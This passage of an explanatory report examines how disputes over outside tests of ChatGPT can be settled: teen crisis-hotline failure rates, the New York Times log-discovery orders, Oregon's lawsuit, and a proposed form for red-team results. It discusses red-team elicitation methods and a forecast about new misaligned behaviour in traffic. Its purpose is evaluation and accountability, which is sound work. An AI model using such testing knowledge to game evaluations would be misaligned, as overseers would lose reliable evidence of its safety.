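The number of displays depends on how many conversations teenagers have and what they discuss. Write N for the number of conversations, w for the share that warrant a hotline, r for the share of those in which ChatGPT displays one, and o for the share of all other conversations in which it displays one unnecessarily. The total number of displays is

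D = N × [w × r + (1 − w) × o]

The Institute's complaint concerns r, while OpenAI's reply, as Fried reports it, concerns D. Suppose that teenagers have a million conversations in July, that 5,000 of them warrant a hotline, and that ChatGPT displays one in 80% of those. In September, after school starts, they have 1.2 million conversations, of which 6,000 warrant a hotline, but ChatGPT displays one in only 75% of those. Ignoring unnecessary displays, the number of times ChatGPT displays a hotline rises from 4,000 to 4,500, but the number of times it fails to display a needed one also rises, from 1,000 to 1,500.

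If OpenAI's figure is a share of conversations instead of a count, growth in use can't explain the increase, but a change in the mix of subjects still could. The Institute's own results show how, if we apply them to 4,000 hypothetical conversations that warrant a hotline, all about either depression or substance use.

| Mix of conversations | Hotlines before launch | Hotlines after launch |
|---|---|---|
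| 1,000 on depression, 3,000 on substance use | 750 | 1,770 |
| 3,000 on depression, 1,000 on substance use | 1,930 | 670 |

The same change in ChatGPT's behaviour more than doubles the number of hotlines in one case and cuts it by about two-thirds in the other. OpenAI's data could therefore show a real improvement for teenagers overall while those who talk about depression get worse help. More unnecessary referrals, like the ones for ADHD, would also raise the total without helping anyone in a crisis.

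The Institute's testers chose the prompts, so the 26% figure does not show how often teenagers go without a referral they need. If 5,000 in every million conversations warranted a referral, and those conversations were as difficult as the Institute's prompts, ChatGPT would fail to give one in 1,300, or 0.13% of all conversations.

This uncertainty has a limited effect on the Institute's rating, which depends on how severe a harm is and how likely it is, on a five-point scale from "unlikely" to "expected". For the most severe harms, the rating is "Unacceptable" at every level of likelihood except "unlikely", where it is "High". If data on real use showed that missed crises are far less common than the tests suggest, the rating would therefore stay the same as long as the Institute still considered them severe and more than unlikely.

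## How such disputes can be settled, and by whom

OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute could not settle their argument about hotlines because each had evidence the other lacked. The Institute had its prompts and ChatGPT's replies to them, while OpenAI had records of what real teenagers saw. The table compares four procedures for checking such evidence.

| Procedure | What it can decide | Who controls the evidence |
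|---|---|---|
| Company review before publication | Whether the tester misunderstood how the product works | The tester has the replies, and the company has the product's records |
| Release of the test prompts | Whether the result depends on wording, format or scoring | Anyone who can use the product |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Whether the developer can predict its own failure rates | The developer |
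| Access ordered by a court or regulator | How often something happens in real traffic | The developer, then whoever receives the logs |

### Reviewing findings and rerunning prompts

The Youth AI Safety Institute asks a company for information before testing its product and shows it the findings before publishing them. The company can correct factual errors but can't approve or edit the report. If it changes the product in the meantime, the Institute says so.

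Letting a company respond before publication works well for catching mistakes about the product. A company that knows parental alerts take three hours to start working can point that out before a tester reports that they never arrive. But it works badly for arguments about frequency, because if the company replies that hotlines appear more often in its own data, the tester can't check the claim without seeing that data.

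Releasing the prompts lets other people test an objection without the company's help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used released prompts to show that the answer format changed the failure rate in the ChatGPT Health cases. But rerunning prompts can't show how many people send similar ones. The product may also have changed since the original test, so testers should release the replies too, so that others can at least grade them again.

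Publishing prompts also makes it easy for a developer to fix the replies to those prompts and nothing else. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. A developer could then complain that it can't judge whether hidden prompts are realistic, so those bodies would need to publish how they chose the prompts, along with some examples.

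### Putting forecasts on the record

Registering a forecast stops a developer from choosing the most flattering way to measure success after seeing the results. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rule as well as their forecasts. The rule rewards a forecast for making the actual outcome probable. If the forecast failure rate is r and the grader flags k of N replies, the score is

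score = −log(probability of k failures in N replies if the true rate is r)

and lower is better. Suppose the grader flags 15 replies in 100,000. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 gave that outcome a probability of about 3.5%, for a score of 3.36. A forecast of 20 gave it 5.2%, for a score of 2.96. The second forecast therefore wins, although both missed by five.

By this rule, deployment simulation did no better on average than a forecast of no change. It looked better on the failures whose rates had changed substantially, but the researchers had not registered that comparison as a hypothesis. Without the registration, a developer could have reported only the favourable comparison.

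The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. This kind of safety claim is useful because it specifies a population and a threshold, so evidence could prove it wrong.

The researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but OpenAI also selected the traffic, ran the grader and counted the failures. An independent auditor could check the outcomes by running the same grader on a random sample of the traffic.

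Critics can also register their test plans. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests recording the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the criteria for a decision. A tester who commits to a set of prompts in advance and publishes every result has a good answer to anyone who accuses them of trying thousands of prompts and reporting only the failures.

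### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and said the Times may have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and chosen its examples from many attempts (Fortune, 2024).

Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* quotes a fuller version of OpenAI's argument, from February 2024. OpenAI said the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts and pasted in parts of the articles it wanted ChatGPT to copy. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," it said. The Times replied that the opening words or sentences of an article were enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*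 (2024).

The newspaper's examples could show that ChatGPT was able to copy articles, but measuring how often users received copies required real conversations. In May 2024, the Times and other news organisations asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their content. OpenAI keeps old conversations in compressed files and must decompress them to search the text, so the two sides negotiated over a sample.

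In its later objection to handing over the whole sample, OpenAI (2025) describes how the proposed size shrank. The news organisations suggested more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The news organisations then asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list that showed only limited information, such as each conversation's date, so OpenAI could not fill the sample with harmless ones.

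When the news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, they estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% would be relevant. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, or 1,200 to 7,200 in a sample of 120 million. If the sample is random, even 200 relevant conversations are enough to estimate their overall share to within about 14% of its true value. But a news outlet that accounted for 5% of those 200 would have only about ten, too few for a reliable estimate.

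OpenAI used the same estimate to argue for disclosing less. The news organisations wanted all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI proposed searching the sample for relevant ones and handing over only those, since more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims.

The choice of search terms could have changed the result. ChatGPT can reproduce an article without naming the newspaper, so a search for the newspaper's name could miss it. If a search found only 40% of the copies, it would count 400 when there were 1,000, and nobody could discover the error without examining the conversations it had left out. The supposedly irrelevant conversations are also evidence about OpenAI's own claim, because nobody can establish what normal people do from unusual conversations alone.

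OpenAI's strongest argument was that handing over the conversations of millions of people who had no part in the case would affect their privacy, even with identifying details removed. People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations. She cited a copyright case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a complete sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so that court had not had to weigh users' privacy.

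District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's decision on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Wang had rejected the proposed search and that Judge Stein also rejected the privacy objection. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Judge Stein reasoned that ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also relied on three safeguards: the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying information, and a court order restricting who could see the conversations.

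Judge Stein was deciding only whether Judge Wang had made a clear error or misapplied the law. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that a complete sample is always better than a search.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copying of protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the judge postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI. The earlier logs matter because nobody can tell from later conversations how often ChatGPT copied articles without the filter.

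These orders determined who could examine the logs but did not establish how often ChatGPT had copied articles. The restrictions that protect users also prevent other researchers from checking the data, so the public will learn the rate only if it appears in an open court filing or at trial.

### Outside tests in Oregon's lawsuit

Oregon sued OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026, seeking $2.035 billion and accusing the company of breaking consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) cites "multiple studies" as evidence that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the lawsuit, according to OPB's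 *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

Outside tests therefore play a large part in the case. *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (Nair, 2026) describes Common Sense Media's assessment as the state's main evidence about how ChatGPT for Teens performs. The state relies on the assessment's findings about missing parental alerts and about accounts that stayed in adult mode after testers said they were 13.

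Tests used to support a claim that OpenAI misled parents have to match the conditions in which the company said its safeguards would work, but they don't have to resemble a teenager's average day. OpenAI's objection about timing is therefore relevant. The company says alerts may take a few hours to start working on newly linked accounts.

Nair reports that OpenAI also said a technical problem may have delayed the alerts. Even if that explains the result, it could still be representative, because the same problem could have affected real families. OpenAI would need to show that the problem affected only the testers.

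Rayfield said his office calculated the sum of money from the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. Neither that number nor a failure rate on chosen prompts shows how many children were harmed. The state says it will prove the amount at trial, where records of real use would be much better evidence. As of 6 December 2026, no court had ruled on Oregon's claims.

### What regulators can demand

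State authorities can also seek evidence during an investigation. In August 2026, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear in an investigation under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. A subpoena duces tecum requires the recipient to produce documents or other evidence.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A chatbot company has to comply only if the European Commission has designated its service as one of these, which limits how far the law applies to chatbot logs.

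The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand access to them, for example through an API. Officials could then run their own prompts, but they would still need usage data to learn how often users send such prompts. The Commission can also ask for information it needs to check whether a company is obeying the Act, though the provision does not mention users' conversations.

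### A form for reporting clean results

Some disagreements would be easier to resolve if testers described their prompts and conclusions more precisely. In July 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposed a standard form for tests that find no failures, with a separate form for each model and kind of harm. The table shows the fields most relevant to representativeness.

| Field | What the tester reports |
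|---|---|
| Elicitation procedure | Whether the test used fixed prompts, an attacker who adapted to the replies, or another method |
| Trial unit | What counts as one independent attempt |
| Distributional coverage | How far the prompts are from each part of real use |
| Semantic consistency | How consistent the results are across different versions of the same prompts |
| Out-of-distribution gap | How often kinds of attack kept out of the main test succeed |
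| Claim licensed | The strongest conclusion the test can support |

The last field prevents a developer from treating every clean result as equally reassuring. Suppose again that a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts. If the failure rate of concern is 1%, that is enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten, which takes 458 independent prompts. If the rate of concern is one in 10,000, the same reduction would take about 46,000 prompts, and the developer could claim only that the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below one in 174.

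The coverage field separates ordinary use from misuse and deliberate attacks, which is sensible because a test can resemble one and not another. But outsiders usually can't measure how far a test's prompts are from a product's real traffic. That distance is also hard to interpret, because two prompts with very different wording may get equally safe replies, while a small change in wording may cause a failure.

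A developer could publish the share of traffic that each kind of prompt makes up. Readers could then reweight the test results to match that traffic or, if the test covered every kind of prompt, at least calculate an upper limit on the real failure rate.

The form is for reporting tests that found no failures, but most public disputes begin when a tester finds one. Critics could still use the same fields and add how many attempts they made and how many replies failed.

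### Testing the objection itself

A company that calls a test unrepresentative should say how the prompts differ from real use, whether the difference makes the product look better or worse, and by how much. Anyone who reports a failure rate should say whose messages it covers, in which product and over what period.

The size of the bias can be written as

B = failure rate in the test ÷ failure rate in the named population

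If B is 5, the test makes failures look five times as common as they are. If B is below 1, it makes them look rarer.

OpenAI's claim that normal people do not use ChatGPT as the Times did meets some of these requirements. OpenAI said the Times worded its prompts to include pasted articles and selected its results from tens of thousands of attempts. Both practices would make copying look more common than it is. But OpenAI did not define "normal people" or estimate how often they received copied text.

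The logs could be used to estimate how often ChatGPT copies news articles for real users. Suppose users paste the opening of an article in 0.003% of conversations, and ChatGPT continues it word for word in 10% of those. The sample of 20 million conversations would then contain 60 copies. OpenAI would be right that copying was rare, but at 500 million conversations a month, ChatGPT would still produce 1,500 copies a month.

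The same test applies to Common Sense Media's claim that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four crisis referrals. The population is 201 prompts that the group judged to warrant a referral, sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, says the results do not describe all ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI could answer the claim by having clinicians review a random sample of real conversations in which teenagers need help, using the same definition of a missed referral. The rate of missed referrals would not necessarily be lower. Real teenagers may describe danger less plainly than testers do. In the ChatGPT Health replication, more natural messages improved the results in one study and worsened them in the other.

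The size of the bias also determines whether the objection changes the conclusion. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT failed to offer any of the three resources 12% of the time, while the Institute allows 5%. ChatGPT would meet that standard in real use only if B were at least 2.4. If B were 2, OpenAI would be right that the prompts were unrepresentative, but ChatGPT would still fail 6% of the time, which is above the limit.
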